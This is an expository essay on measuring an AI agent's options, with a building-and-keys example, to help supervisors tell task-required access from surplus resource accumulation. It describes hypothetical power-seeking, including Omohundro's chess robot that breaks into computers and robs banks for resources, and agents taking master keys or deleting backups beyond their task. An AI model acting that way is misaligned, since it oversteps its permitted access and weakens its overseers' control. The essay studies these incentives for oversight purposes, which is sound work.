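# Measuring an AI agent's options and telling surplus resource accumulation from the access a task needs

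## Agents, options and two reasons for gaining access

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Its option set is the range of futures it can bring about from its current situation. Someone with savings, a passport and a free month has more options than someone in a prison cell, and researchers in several fields have tried to measure such differences. The simplest method is to count the states an agent can reach. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, gives in bits how much an agent's actions can determine its future. POWER, a measure from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, averages how well an agent could do over many different goals.

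An AI system working on a long task may acquire money, computing time, passwords and permissions. The task needs some of these. For example, a program that books flights has to be able to pay for them. Others may go well beyond the task and be useful for almost anything. In AI safety, a measure of options might help a supervisor tell a system that gathers all-purpose resources from one that gains only the access its task requires. Whether it does depends on details that a very small example can show.

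### A building with keys

An agent stands in the lobby of a building with seven other rooms, A to G. At a desk, it chooses once whether to take no key, a pass that opens room A, or a master key that opens all seven rooms. It then makes one move, either staying in the lobby or entering a room that its key opens, and it remains there permanently. The keys are free and the locks never fail. The agent's task is to be in room A.

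| Choice at the desk | Places where the agent can end | Number of places | Can it end in room A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Lobby | 1 | No |
| Pass | Lobby, A | 2 | Yes |
| Master key | Lobby, A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 8 | Yes |

The pass and the master key serve the task equally well, although the master key leaves four times as many endings open.

Theorists describe a situation like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail to settle what can happen next. Before the agent moves, a state in the lobby must include the key the agent holds, because the key affects what it can do. Being in the lobby with the pass and being there with the master key are therefore different states. After the move the key has no further effect, so the state only needs to include the agent's location. That makes twelve states: one at the desk, three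 in the lobby after the choice of key, and eight resting places. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. For each state and action, the MDP gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. In the building, every such probability is 0 or 1.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. For the task of being in room A, the reward is 1 for each step in that room and 0 in every other state. The *discount rate* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the lobby with the pass and walks into room A receives 0 at the first step, then discounted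 rewards of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 9. The highest total it can collect is also 9 with the master key, and 0 with no key.

This best attainable total is the *optimal value* of the state, and a policy that attains it from every state is an *optimal policy*. The building has more than one optimal policy because the pass and the master key lead to equally high totals from the desk. Optimal policies score best in the model, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a policy learned in training may differ substantially from an optimal one. Results about optimal policies are therefore evidence about incentives, and testing is needed to find out what a particular trained system will do.

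### Option sets, reachable sets and horizons

Take the reward function away from an MDP and what remains is an account of what the agent can do, with nothing about what it is trying to do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a "rewardless" MDP of this sort. For each policy they add up the discounted time that the agent can expect to spend in each state:

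visit distribution = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability of being in each state at step t)

The set of visit distributions available from a state represents the agent's options there. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the discounted time spent in each state multiplied by that state's reward. The optimal value is the largest such sum over the set. The environment fixes the set, and the goal only determines which member is best.

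An agent's *option set* is the set of futures it can bring about from a given state by some choice of actions. These futures can be described coarsely, as end states, or finely, as distributions over visited states. In the building, end states are enough because the agent moves once and then stops. Elsewhere they can mislead. Turner and colleagues use an example that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) retells as a choice among rooms that the agent can never leave. The left room and the right room each contain two connected states. On the right, the agent can settle in either state. On the left, it can settle only in the lower one and has to step back down after any visit to the upper one. An agent in the lower state can reach two states in either room, so counting states doesn't distinguish the rooms. But Turner and colleagues list three visit distributions on the right (stay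 put, move up and stay there, or alternate) and only two on the left.

The *reachable set* is the set of states an agent can get to from its current state within a given number of steps. Its size depends on the *horizon*, which is how many steps ahead a measure counts, or how strongly it discounts later ones. From the desk, an agent can reach no place beyond the lobby in one step, but it can reach all eight places in two. If we compared agents at the desk using a one-step horizon, the keys would seem to make no difference.

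Discounting replaces a cutoff with a soft horizon. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) multiply the discounted time in each state by 1 − γ so that the shares add up to one. Suppose that the process continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops. A state's share is then the chance that the agent is there when the process stops. An agent that leaves the lobby with the master key for room C has shares of 0.1 for the lobby and 0.9 for room C when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.5, both shares are 0.5. As γ approaches 0, the eight options become almost indistinguishable, because the process almost always stops before the agent has gone anywhere. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, an effective horizon of order 1/(1 − γ), which is about ten steps for γ = 0.9 and about two for γ = 0.5.

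Ji and colleagues also let policies randomise, which makes the option set a geometric shape instead of a list. An agent with the pass can divide probability between the lobby and room A in any proportion, so its options form a line segment with two ends. With the master key, the options form a solid with eight corners. The counts of 1, 2 and 8 still work as counts of corners, which are the futures the agent can bring about without randomising.

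The building is easier to analyse than most real cases because each option set contains the one before it. A holder of the master key can do whatever a holder of the pass can do by leaving the other six rooms alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a parallel point about free information, which never removes a prospect from an agent's set because the agent can always act as if it had not learned anything. When one set contains another, we can tell which is larger without a formula, but often neither set contains the other. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives the case of a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel. Each can do things that the other cannot, so ranking their option sets requires something further, such as a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is).

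### Reasons to want a key

An agent with a task in room A has an obvious reason to take a key that opens room A. Another reason to take keys, unrelated to room A, is that they may be useful later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and attribute this to the value of being prepared. A master key is valuable in the same way because it will probably help with whatever the agent later needs from the building, at least if the agent can move more than once.

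The best-known argument that artificial agents would act on this second kind of reason goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps an agent achieve almost all goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations,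 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, and he pointed out that people don't use it for filing tax returns, which they also do for convergent reasons.

The thesis concerns what is useful across goals, which can include what the agent needs for its current goal. This makes it hard to sort an agent's reasons for acquiring something. Omohundro's standard case is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from his website, Self-Aware Systems, explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire chess tutors. It therefore develops subgoals of getting more of both, by breaking into computers and robbing banks if need be. The robot makes each of these acquisitions for the sake of chess, but computing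 power and money are also useful for almost any goal, so both reasons can apply to the same theft.

### Task-required and surplus access

We can draw a sharper line by asking how much access the task needs, regardless of the agent's reasons for gaining it. *Task-required access* is the least access with which an agent can do its assigned task to a stated standard of success. *Surplus access* is any access the agent gains beyond that. In the building example, the pass is the task-required access, and an agent that takes the master key has surplus access to rooms B to G. Its access to room A isn't surplus, because the task requires it.

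Usefulness alone doesn't distinguish surplus access from the access a task needs. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, an action has instrumental value when it improves the expected outcome, and any improvement is relative to some alternative. Measured from the lobby with γ = 0.9, the best attainable value is 0 with no key and 9 with either the pass or the master key. An agent could truthfully say that it took the master key because the key helps with the task, but the access is still surplus because the pass would have helped as much.

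What counts as surplus therefore depends on the alternatives. If the desk had run out of passes, the master key would be the least access that would let the agent do its task, and none of that access would be surplus.

The standard of success matters as much. Suppose the locks sometimes fail, so that the pass works 98 percent of the time and the master key 99.9 percent. The pass is enough for a standard of 95 percent, but a standard of 99 percent requires the master key. Bostrom gives the extreme case of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. So if the standard is "as likely as possible to succeed", almost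 nothing is surplus. The definition can separate surplus from needed access only if someone sets a definite standard beforehand, such as 95 percent, and for many real tasks nobody has.

Neither definition depends on the agent's motive. The pass and the master key are equally useful to an agent that cares only about room A, so it might pick one at random and end up with surplus access it never sought. An agent that hoped to roam the whole building but found only passes at the desk would have no surplus access. Surplus access is therefore weaker evidence about an agent's aims than it may seem, though a supervisor may still want to know about it because the agent can enter the six extra rooms whatever its motive.

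A measure of options need not depend on the agent's task. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that how powerful an agent is should not depend on its final goals if a notion of power is to predict what agents do when those goals are unknown. This is a sensible requirement for a predictive measure, and the counts in the key example meet it. But suppose the agent's new task is to be in room E. The desk has no pass for that room, so the master key is now task-required and the access it gives is no longer surplus. The building and keys are the same, so the agent can still end in 1, 2 or 8 places. Can a measure of options, alone or with something added, show which access is surplus?

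## Counting options and valuing them

Economists have compared option sets since at least the 1970s. A menu, or opportunity set, is the set of things a person can choose from, and some economists have tried to rank menus by how much freedom they give the chooser. Pattanaik and Xu wanted a ranking that ignored the chooser's preferences, because they thought that freedom has value beyond helping people get good things. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) starts from three mild-looking axioms and proves that the only ranking that satisfies all three is by the number of options.

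### Three axioms that lead to counting

The no-choice axiom holds that all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is. The monotonicity axiom holds that a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. The independence axiom holds that adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank against each other, provided neither menu already had it.

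Comparing two key rings shows why these require a count. If we leave out the lobby, one opens rooms A and B, and the other opens C, D and E.

1. A alone and C alone offer equal freedom, by the no-choice axiom. Add B to both. By independence, {A, B} equals {B, C}.
2. B alone and D alone are equal for the same reason. Add C to both, and {B, C} equals {C, D}. So {A, B} equals {C, D}.
3. By monotonicity, {D, E} beats {D}. Add C to both, and {C, D, E} beats {C, D}. It therefore beats {A, B} as well.

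We can show that any two menus of the same size rank equally by swapping one room at a time, and each additional room makes a menu rank higher.

Monotonicity and independence are enough to rank the master key above the pass, because the master key opens everything the pass opens and more. The no-choice axiom matters when neither menu contains the other. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, showed that without it, we can give each option any positive weight, rank menus by total weight, and still satisfy monotonicity and independence. If A and B weigh 3 each and the other rooms weigh 1 each, the ring for A and B scores 6 and the ring for C, D and E scores 3, which reverses the ranking by count. Only comparisons in which one menu contains the other come out the same under all such weightings.

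Klemisch-Ahlert also gave a reason to doubt the no-choice axiom. Suppose one person's only option is a life with enough food and the basic liberties, while another's only option is starvation under severe restrictions. Neither has a choice, but she did not think we should call them equally free.

### Copies of the same room

Suppose the landlord divides room B with a thin wall and gives each half a door. With the master key, the agent could reach eight places before and can now reach nine, although it has gained almost nothing.

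This result follows from the independence axiom. If the halves are B1 and B2, then A alone and B1 alone are equal, so adding B2 to both means {A, B2} must equal {B1, B2}, even though the first menu offers two different rooms and the second offers two halves of one. Pattanaik and Xu recognized the problem. Klemisch-Ahlert quotes their remark that the axiom's major failure is to ignore how similar the options are, and they call counting a "naive principle" in their own summary. The problem is worse for software than for buildings, because whoever models a computer system decides how finely to divide it and can count a folder of a thousand log files as one option or a thousand.

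One repair is to count groups of similar options. Nehring and Puppe's handbook chapter *Diversity* describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu, who sort a menu into groups whose members are all similar to one another and count the fewest groups needed. The divided room B then counts as one option again. But the proposal treats any two options as either similar or not, so it can't reflect that two offices on different floors are less alike than two halves of one office.

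Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, allow for degrees by counting attributes instead of options:

diversity of a menu = total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has

Each attribute counts once in the sum, however many options share it. Their standard illustration uses whales, rhinos and sharks. Suppose the attribute "mammal" has weight 2, the attributes peculiar to whales have a total weight of 1, those peculiar to rhinos also total 1, and those peculiar to sharks total 3. Each species alone then scores 3. Whales and sharks together score 6, but whales and rhinos score only 4 because "mammal" counts once. Similarly, B1 and B2 share nearly every attribute, so the wall adds almost nothing. An option therefore never adds more to a large menu than to a smaller menu contained in it.

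Finding the weights is difficult. Any group of options might share an attribute, so a menu of n options can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 attributes, which is 255 for the eight places in the building. Nehring and Puppe reduce the number by allowing only attributes that fit a pattern, such as the branches of a biological classification. Someone still has to decide which attributes matter and how much. For a computer system, the attributes might be "can spend money" or "can run code", and two supervisors could reasonably weight these differently.

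Klemisch-Ahlert herself proposed placing options in a space and comparing their range. If an employee may already buy a desk for £100 or £500, permission to buy one for £300 adds no range, but permission to buy one for £900 does. She observed that range and number can conflict. Ten desks priced between £100 and £200 are more options than two desks at £100 and £900, but they cover a narrower range.

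### Options that nobody wants

Measuring range or diversity alone doesn't exclude worthless options. If room F is flooded, it differs a good deal from the dry rooms, and a measure of variety could even give it extra weight. To exclude it, we need to know something about what people want.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that the freedom a menu offers depends on how good its options are, and that judging this should take some account of the person's own preferences. Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, took the other main approach and considered a whole set of preferences that a person might reasonably have. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, expressed both approaches in a common form. They call an option *essential* to a menu if removing it leaves the chooser with less freedom. With a set of reasonable preferences, an option is essential if at least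 one of those preferences ranks it best on the menu. The flooded room is then not essential, but each dry room is as long as a reasonable person might want it most.

Counting all options is the special case in which every option is always essential. At the other extreme, only the person's favorite option on each menu is essential, so a menu is only as good as its best option. By that standard, an agent that wants to be in room A gains nothing from having the master key instead of the pass.

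Puppe and Xu consider a rule that pools two menus, finds the essential options in the pool, and favours the menu that supplied more of them. They show that this rule can rank menus in a circle, and their counterexample can be restated with keys to a building. One key opens three small meeting rooms, another opens a workshop and a darkroom, and a third opens a great hall that every reasonable person prefers to any of the meeting rooms. The meeting-room key beats the workshop key by three essential options to two, and the workshop key beats the hall key by two to one. But when we pool the hall with the meeting rooms, only the hall is essential, so the hall key beats the meeting-room key by one to nothing.

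Researchers also disagree about whose preferences to use. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, discusses Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical education, after which he comes to prefer farming. If we go by Bob's current preferences, the ban has not reduced his freedom, since his favourite option is still open. Using reasonable preferences avoids this result, but Costella points out that there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". She proposes using actual preferences to work out how far accepting or rejecting each option lets a person express herself.

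That solution suits questions about human freedom, but a measure restricted to reasonable preferences can exclude options that an AI agent's supervisor needs to know about. Few reasonable people would want to delete a company's backups, for example, so the measure would give no weight to an agent's ability to delete them.

Some recent work on AI returns to something close to a count, partly to avoid guessing what people want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of how much power humans have, which an AI system would try to protect. They list possible goals and weight them equally. For a person who can choose between k goals and attain any of them for certain, the measure equals log₂ k, so it ranks people as a count would. Uncertain goals count for less. With the setting they recommend, a goal that the person can attain with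 probability one half adds a quarter as much to the sum inside the logarithm as a certain one. Because all goals carry equal weight, listing the two halves of room B as separate goals still raises the score.

### Preference for flexibility

People also want many options because they may not yet know what they will want, which is a separate reason from valuing freedom itself. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out how this uncertainty shows up in a person's choices.

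A traveller who knows that it will rain values a bag by the best thing in it for rain. If one bag holds an umbrella and another a sun hat, a bag with both is worth no more to her than the one with the umbrella. A traveller who doesn't know the weather may prefer the bag with both to either of the others. Kreps studied choosers of the second sort, for whom a menu is always at least as good as any part of it and two menus together can be better than each. He added one consistency condition: if some extra options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after that menu has grown. He proved that anyone who chooses among finite menus in this way behaves as if adding up, over possible future tastes, the value of the best option under each:

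V(menu) = Σₛ max U(x, s), where the maximum is over the options x on the menu

Here s is a taste the chooser might turn out to have, and U(x, s) is how good option x would be for someone with that taste. The maximum is inside the sum because the chooser learns her taste before she picks. In later versions, such as the one in *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the probability of each taste is a separate factor, so the formula averages the best available value over possible tastes, much as POWER averages it over possible reward functions.

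Those probabilities are hard to recover from behaviour. As Sadowski (2009) explains in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, the earlier representations can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it would be. Someone who values access to room E at 0.2 may think there is a 20 percent chance of needing it for something worth 1, or a 2 percent chance of needing it for something worth 10. Sadowski's remedy is to let choices among menus depend on outside information. If the traveller pays more for the bag with the umbrella after a forecast of rain, we learn something about her beliefs. A supervisor who sees an agent buy a master key learns that the agent values the extra rooms, but can't tell from that one purchase how likely the agent thinks it is to need them.

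Kreps's formula is also closely related to diversity. Suppose every option either serves a taste completely, with value 1, or fails to serve it, with value 0. The best value under a taste is then 1 whenever at least one option on the menu serves it, so the sum is the total probability of the tastes the menu can serve. This is Nehring and Puppe's formula with "serves taste s" as the attribute and the probability of s as its weight. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* develops the connection formally and uses it to give a short proof of Kreps's theorem. For an agent with an uncertain task, the weights could be the probabilities of the possible tasks.

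### What the master key is worth

Suppose the agent chooses its key before it learns which room it must reach. The probability is 0.8 that the room is A and 0.2 that it is one of the other six. The agent then learns the room and makes its move. Reaching the right room is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0, without discounting.

- Value of the pass = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- Value of the master key = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1

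The extra rooms are therefore worth 0.2. This is their *option value*, which is how much the larger option set raises the expected value of the best available choice. (Environmental economists sometimes use the term more narrowly, for a premium that people pay to avoid risk.) If the desk charges more for the master key than for the pass, the agent should pay up to 0.2 extra. The same limit applies if holding the master key brings a delay or a risk instead of a fee, so long as we measure all of these on the same scale as the task.

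The probabilities determine how the 0.2 divides among the rooms. If the only alternative to room A is room E, a key that opens just those two is worth 1, and the other five rooms add nothing. If the six rooms are equally likely, each is worth about 0.033. A count would give all six the same weight in both cases.

### Choices that cannot be undone

The value of 0.2 also depends on the agent learning its task later and being unable to come back to the desk for another key. Two papers from 1974 showed why this combination matters. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of natural land. They found that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will be too quick to take a step that nobody can reverse. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under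 Uncertainty*.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide next year. A dam would bring benefits of 10 this year and 55 afterwards. The undammed valley brings nothing this year, and afterwards will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability. The government will know which by next year.

Damming the valley now is worth 65, and damming it next year is worth 55. Left undammed, the valley is equally likely to prove worth 100 or nothing, so a planner who works with averages values it at 50. The planner concludes that waiting is worth at most 55, and builds now. But a government that waits can keep the valley if it proves to be worth 100 and build the dam if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth half of 100 plus half of 55, or 77.5, which is more than building now. Arrow and Fisher call the value of being able to act on later information *quasi-option value*. Here it is 22.5, the difference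 between 77.5 and the planner's 55.

If the agent at the desk had to commit to a room before learning its task, it would choose room A with either key and succeed 80 percent of the time, so the master key's extra rooms would be worth nothing. They would also be worth nothing if the agent could return after learning its task and exchange the pass for a master key for free. If the exchange carried a fee of 0.1, which the agent would pay one time in five, the extra rooms would be worth 0.02. If the exchange were free but the desk refused it half the time, they would be worth 0.1. An agent that can reliably get more access when it needs it therefore has little reason to hold that access in advance just in case a task needs it.

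### The same keys under different tasks

Go back to the original desk, where the agent chooses once, and vary only the probability that the task is room A.

| Probability that the task is room A | Value of the pass | Value of the master key | Option value of the extra rooms | Extra places by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
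| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The count in the last column is the same for every task, so it doesn't show when another option is no longer worth what the agent gives up for it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) quotes a maxim from the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". An agent that followed this maxim would take the master key even if its task were certainly room A, and would give up anything except options to get it.

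The option value does depend on the task. In the top row, the task is certain and the pass is enough, so the extra rooms are worth nothing, which agrees with calling them surplus. In the bottom row, they are worth as much as the task itself. But these figures depend on probabilities that someone has to supply, and the supervisor and the agent may disagree about them. A supervisor who has assigned room A and won't change the assignment will value the extra rooms at 0. An agent that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sent to room E instead will value them at 0.001, which is reason enough to take the master key if doing so has no drawback.

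## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can determine its future

To compute an option value, we need a list of possible tasks and a probability for each. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure called *empowerment* that requires neither. They wanted a more general alternative to utility functions, which researchers had to design and adjust case by case. Empowerment depends only on what an agent's actions do to the world and what the agent can sense afterwards. They defined it as the information-theoretic capacity of the agent's "actuation channel", the link from its actions to its later sensor readings. Salge and colleagues list money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees, and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium among the things this one calculation is supposed to cover.

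### Actions as messages

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, deals with how much a receiver can learn from a signal that noise may have corrupted. A sender chooses an input, and the receiver sees an output that depends on it. For empowerment, the input is the agent's action and the output is the state the agent senses later. An observer could work out the action from the later state only if the action made a difference to that state.

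*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H(S) = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Suppose an agent with the master key picks one of its eight possible places at random, each with probability 1/8. Someone who knows this but hasn't seen where the agent went is uncertain by 3 bits, which is how many yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one place in eight. If they then learn which move the agent chose, they know the place exactly. The uncertainty that remains once the action is known, written H(S | A), is therefore 0. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

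I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here it is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If the same agent tosses a coin to decide between the lobby and room A, the mutual information is only 1 bit, and if it always goes to room A, it is 0, because nothing was uncertain to begin with. So mutual information depends on how the agent chooses as well as on what its actions do. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce. That maximum is the agent's empowerment:

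empowerment = max I(A; S), where the maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) for the action

With a horizon of n steps, A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent senses after the last one.

### The keys in bits

When every action has exactly one outcome, H(S | A) is always 0, and empowerment is just the largest entropy the agent could give its final state. Entropy is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among them with equal probability. The result is

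empowerment = log₂ (number of reachable states)

An agent in the lobby with one move left therefore has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits with no key, log₂ 2 = 1 bit with the pass and log₂ 8 = 3 bits with the master key. In a world without chance, empowerment ranks key rings in the same order as a count of reachable outcomes. It also shares that count's weakness of depending on how the space is divided. If the landlord divides room B in two, the agent's empowerment with the master key rises from 3 bits to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

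Empowerment settles how finely to divide the world, which a plain count leaves open. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as the options "available and visible to the organism". If the agent can't tell the two halves of room B apart, they are one sensed state and the wall adds nothing to its empowerment. Likewise, an agent that can sense only whether it is in the lobby has 1 bit of empowerment with either the master key or the pass.

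Klyubin and his co-authors tested this directly in their 2005 experiments. They placed an agent on a grid with a box in the middle and computed its empowerment over five steps from each square. When the agent could push the box and perceive it, empowerment was higher near the box, because two routes to the same square might leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was the same everywhere, as though there were no box. A box that the agent couldn't push was only an obstacle, so it lowered empowerment nearby whether or not the agent could perceive it.

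This definition suits a theory of what an organism should want, but it is less useful to a supervisor, because an agent that can delete a company's backups but never finds out whether they are gone gains no empowerment from that ability. A supervisor can instead measure the channel from the agent's actions to a state the supervisor cares about. Tsiokos (2026) does something similar in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, computing empowerment for a chosen output, usually a position in the world outside the agent. The choice of output then matters as much as the choice of weights did for diversity.

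### A pass that sometimes fails

Suppose the pass fails one time in ten, leaving the agent in the lobby. The agent can still reach both places, so counting them still gives 2. But an observer who finds the agent in the lobby can no longer tell whether it chose to stay or tried the door and failed. Information theorists call this a Z-channel, in which one input (staying) always produces the same output and the other (trying the door) sometimes produces that output by mistake.

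Let the agent try the door with probability x. It ends in room A with probability 0.9x. Write h(p) for the entropy of an event with probability p, so that h(0.9) is about 0.469 bits. If the agent stays, its final place is certain, and if it tries the door, the remaining uncertainty is h(0.9). Then

I(A; S) = h(0.9x) − x h(0.9)

With x = 0.5, the mutual information is 0.993 − 0.234, or about 0.758 bits. It is highest at a slightly lower x, about 0.456, because trying the door is the less reliable way to send a signal. The agent then ends in room A with probability 0.411, and the mutual information is 0.977 − 0.214, or about 0.763 bits. The faulty lock has therefore reduced the agent's empowerment with the pass from 1 bit to about 0.76.

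For a lock that works with probability β, the maximum is

empowerment = log₂ (1 + 2^(−h(β)/β))

We can read the expression in brackets as an effective number of options. The lobby and a room behind a perfect lock would each count as 1. With β = 0.9, the room counts as about 0.70. If all seven locks fail one time in ten, the master key gives log₂ (1 + 7 × 0.70), or about 2.56 bits instead of 3.

A room behind a lock that works half the time counts as exactly 0.25, which happens to be the weight that Heitzig and Potham's recommended setting gives to a goal attainable with probability one half. The contribution falls quickly at lower success rates, and a stolen password that works one time in ten is worth about 0.05 bits. A supervisor may well worry about such a password despite its low value, particularly if the agent can keep trying. An agent with time for ten independent attempts gets in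 65 percent of the time, which raises the password's value to about 0.45 bits.

### Computing capacity step by step

Few channels have a formula this short. For the rest, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It needs a table of the probability of each outcome for each action, and it improves a guess about how often the agent should choose each action. Salge and colleagues set out the steps for empowerment:

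1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall, averaging over the actions.
3. Give each action a score, which is the average over its outcomes of log₂ (probability of the outcome under this action ÷ overall probability of the outcome). An action scores highly if it leads to outcomes that the other actions rarely produce.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
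5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average score hardly changes. The average score is the estimate of empowerment.

For the faulty pass, the algorithm gets very close after one update:

| Round | Probability of trying the door | Score for staying | Score for trying | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.862 | 0.654 | 0.758 |
| After one update | 0.464 | 0.780 | 0.743 | 0.763 |
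| Limit | 0.456 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.763 |

Staying has the higher score at first, so the algorithm raises its probability. This makes the lobby a less surprising outcome, which lowers the score for staying. The process settles when both scores are equal. Every action must start with a probability above 0, because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0.

The arithmetic is simple, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. An agent with five possible moves has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut called "impoverished empowerment", which keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extends each from the point where it ends.

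### Noise that the agent does not control

The faulty lock lowered empowerment, and randomness that spreads the agent over more places doesn't raise it. Suppose the lobby has a lift that takes whoever steps in to one of the seven rooms at random, and stepping in is the only thing the agent can do. The agent can reach seven places, and the uncertainty about where it will end up is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. Knowing the agent's action doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so we subtract the same 2.81 bits and get an empowerment of 0. If the agent can also stay in the lobby, it can reach all eight places, but its empowerment is only 1 bit because its only choice is between staying and taking the lift.

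Tsiokos ran two checks of this kind. In a system that moves but has only one available action, empowerment was 0 bits at horizons of one, two and three steps. In another, an outside schedule determined the next state and the agent's actions had no effect. The correct model again gave 0 bits, but a model that wrongly treated the schedule as the agent's action gave 1 bit. This mistake is easy to make with real records. If a company's files move to a new server every night whatever the agent does, and the agent's log lists the move, an analyst could credit the agent with control it doesn't have. The table of probabilities has to show what would happen if someone set the action independently of everything else. Records of what usually followed the action aren't enough, because an outside cause may have produced both the action and what followed.

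Other agents can also be a source of noise. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, simulated agents that couldn't accurately predict a neighbour lost empowerment by interacting with it. Agents that maximised their empowerment therefore avoided each other, even without a rule against collisions.

### Fixed plans and plans that react

In most early work, an agent chose its whole sequence of actions in advance and carried it out without using any new observations. Researchers call such a sequence *open-loop*. In a *closed-loop* plan, later actions can depend on what the agent has sensed so far.

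Suppose the lift has two buttons, for rooms A and B, and a fault makes them equally likely to be wired correctly or swapped. A light inside the lift shows which. If an agent is already committed to using the lift, the open-loop plan "step in, press the upper button" leads to each room half the time, as does the same plan with the lower button. We can't infer the agent's plan from its final room, so its open-loop empowerment is 0. If it can read the light before pressing a button, it can reach whichever room it chooses, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

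When nothing is random, an agent can foresee everything it will sense, so the two versions give the same result. The building with working locks gives 0, 1 and 3 bits either way. Salge and colleagues report that Philippe Capdepuy found an example in which feedback increases empowerment, but they expected that including feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and require much more computation. The difference may be larger for an agent that works with software, because it reads error messages and tries something else. An open-loop figure could seriously understate what such an agent can do.

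Ji and colleagues use closed-loop plans throughout, which they call *skills*. A skill is a policy that the agent selects at the start and follows to the end, reacting to whatever state it finds itself in. There are too many skills to list. Even on a grid of 25 squares with five actions, there are 5²⁵ ways to assign one action to each square, or about 300 million billion. So they draw hundreds of random reward functions, find the best policy for each, and run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on those policies alone. This gives a lower bound on empowerment, since including a missed policy could raise the estimate but not lower it.

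### How far ahead to look

So far the agent has had one move left. In the next case, it is back at the desk and still has to choose a key, and we count only its location at the end of the horizon.

| Situation | Empowerment one move ahead | Empowerment two moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| At the desk | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| In the lobby, no key | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| In the lobby, pass | 1 bit | 1 bit |
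| In the lobby, master key | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Measured one move ahead, an agent's empowerment rises from 0 bits to 3 when it takes the master key. Measured over both moves, its empowerment was already 3 bits before it took a key, since "take the master key, enter room E" was one of its possible plans. Taking the master key preserves its options but doesn't add any. Taking the pass gives up 2 bits, and taking no key gives up all 3.

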